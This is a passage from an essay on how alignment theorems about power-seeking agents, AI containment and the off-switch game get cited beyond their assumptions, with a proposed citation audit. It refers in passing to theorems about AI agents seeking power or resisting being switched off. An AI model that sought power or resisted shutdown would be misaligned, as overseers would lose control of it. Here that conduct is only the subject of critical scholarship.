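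In their definition, a bold style extends a result's implications, while a cautious one may specify where the result applies and what it requires. The boldness score therefore partly measures whether authors state the conditions on their results. It ran from about −4.7 to 4.5 and had almost no relation to reviewers' ratings. Among papers with similar ratings in the same subfield and year, each extra point of boldness was associated with about 24 more citations, compared with about 89 for each extra point from reviewers.

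This is the best evidence so far that researchers in the field have something to gain from leaving conditions out of an abstract. It is still a correlation, and authors who write boldly may also promote their work harder. Writing in several theoretical subfields, such as kernel methods, tended to be more cautious than in applied ones, so people who prove theorems may face less pressure to write boldly. The sharp rise in boldness that Qiu and colleagues found after 2023, which they attribute largely to AI writing tools, came too late to explain the alignment slogans.

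### Incentives in alignment research

Turner gave limited space as a reason for leaving out the general condition. But page limits can't explain much of the over-reading, since his blog posts had no page limit and Russell had a whole book.

**At least some people also valued a theorem about power-seeking as a means of persuading other researchers.** *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) includes a sample assessment of a proof that optimal agents tend to seek power. According to the assessment, the proof should reduce the risk from AI partly because it will "help increase community consensus around the importance of power-seeking". The assessment also says that the result holds "under weak assumptions", which understates the need for optimal behaviour and environments with the right symmetry. Any effect of this motive on how Turner and colleagues worded their paper is conjecture.

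**The shortage of people able to check the proofs is partly documented.** The power-seeking paper is hard to read, as its critic's count of definitions showed, but nobody seems to have measured how many of its admirers understood it. People can also read too much into a simple proof. The containment proof is short enough for a computer science student to check in an afternoon, and it led to some of the worst headlines.

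The idea that pressure from funders contributed is conjecture in alignment research, though there is evidence for it in medicine. Greenberg obtained nine funded grant proposals that discussed the amyloid claim and found biased or invented support in eight of them, sometimes in the passages that justified the request for money. He had asked for 27, and the 18 he didn't obtain might have looked different. Nobody seems to have done a similar study of alignment grants. Cohen's essay for a prize competition is a small counterexample, because it stated its assumptions in full.

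The explanation that policymakers demanded firm statements is also conjecture, and the limited evidence points against it. The official reports of 2024 and 2025 contained plainer warnings about the theorems' assumptions than the papers' titles did. This may be because governments had asked for a balanced summary of the evidence.

Incentives also leave a lot unexplained. Bales and Tarsney work on the same questions as the people who overstated these results, and both say clearly what the theorems don't show. Incentives might explain that difference, since both are philosophers, who may get more credit for drawing distinctions than for announcing discoveries. But a difference between fields doesn't explain why Turner wrote both the broad title and the blunt disclaimer for the same paper.

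### Is a short title to blame?

A title can't include every condition, such as finiteness, and this is the usual defence of authors. Readers of a technical paper should know that the title is only a label. A specialist could tell from the containment paper's subtitle, "Lessons from Computability Theory", what kind of impossibility to expect.

The defence excuses missing conditions better than it excuses the choice of words. The containment paper could have been called *No Algorithm Can Recognise Every Harmful Program*, which is shorter than its full title and much closer to its theorem. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* could have been called *Most Reward Functions Favour Keeping Options Open*, which is one word longer. That title still omits the conditions on the environment, but readers would be unlikely to take it for a prediction that machines will seize control. It might also have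 attracted fewer readers.

A modest title doesn't by itself prevent a result from being cited beyond its assumptions. *The Off-Switch Game* has a title that makes no claim, but its result became a slogan after one of its authors summarised it for the public.

Authors therefore deserve the most blame, because they chose most of the broad wording and could easily have changed it. Readers deserve a smaller but substantial share, since in most cases they could have found the caveat in the source they were citing. Incentives probably made both kinds of carelessness more common, but nobody has shown that they changed the wording of any of these results. The main exception is the argument about reward, for which the journalists were mostly to blame.

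### A citation audit

That ranking rests on a few prominent cases. A citation audit, which checks a large sample of citations against their source, would be a better basis, but there seems to be no published audit of any alignment theorem. Thorstad and other critics examine what the theorems prove, not how accurately other people cite them. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists, an undergraduate could have done the audit of the painkiller letter in a few hours. Auditing citations of a theorem would take longer because a theorem has more conditions to check.

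The 2021 paper by Turner and colleagues would be a good place to start, since it has a definite text and several dated versions. An audit could work like this:

1. Collect the papers, reports and forum posts that cite it, and draw 400 at random. That is enough to estimate a percentage to within about five points.
2. Find every sentence in them that cites the theorem, and set aside those that only list it as related work. Two people then label the rest independently, without seeing who wrote them. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* has a suitable set of labels: supported, overstated, contradicted, interpretation and not covered.
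3. Record which conditions each sentence keeps: optimal behaviour, the symmetry of the environment, the fact that "most" counts reward functions, and the technical meaning of power.
4. Compare every overstated sentence with the title, abstract and main text of the version it cites. If it repeats the title or abstract, the authors share the blame. If the abstract has the condition and the sentence doesn't, the reader dropped it.
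5. Do the same for *The Off-Switch Game* and for a theorem in machine learning that has nothing to do with AI risk.

The comparison in the last step would show whether alarming results are cited beyond their assumptions more often than reassuring ones, and whether alignment differs from the rest of machine learning. Baethge and Jergas recommend using two independent raters and clearly reporting how many citations were checked, both of which would be essential here. At ten minutes per document, each rater would need about 67 hours.

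The paper's different versions also provide a natural experiment on whether the authors' wording matters. If it does, people who cited the conference version, which has a plainer abstract, should have been more careful than those who cited the 2021 preprint. Incentives would be harder to test, but one could check whether the same writers omit more conditions in grant proposals and abstracts than in technical sections.

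For expected utility there is no single paper to audit, so researchers would have to trace the claim itself, as Greenberg did. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* shows that this can be done on a larger scale. One of its two networks, for a claim about water use, has 2,926 documents and 2,803 citations. It calculates the proportion of citation paths that end in a document that doesn't contain the claim, or that states it without citing anything. Many paths for the expected utility slogan would presumably end at von Neumann and Morgenstern, who didn't make the claim.

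Language models could do much of the sorting. Zyskind's results suggest giving a model the full text and asking it to check one claim at a time, because its ordinary summaries are unreliable. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used eight models to score how far 10,641 claims in machine learning papers went beyond the papers' own evidence. On a small sample, the scores agreed reasonably well with those of two human evaluators (0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement). This agreement is good enough for picking out suspicious sentences, but people should make the final decision. They would also have to decide in advance whether a sentence that copies the paper's title word for word counts as correct, because much of the authors' share of the blame depends on that choice. An ordinary check of quotations would mark it as correct.
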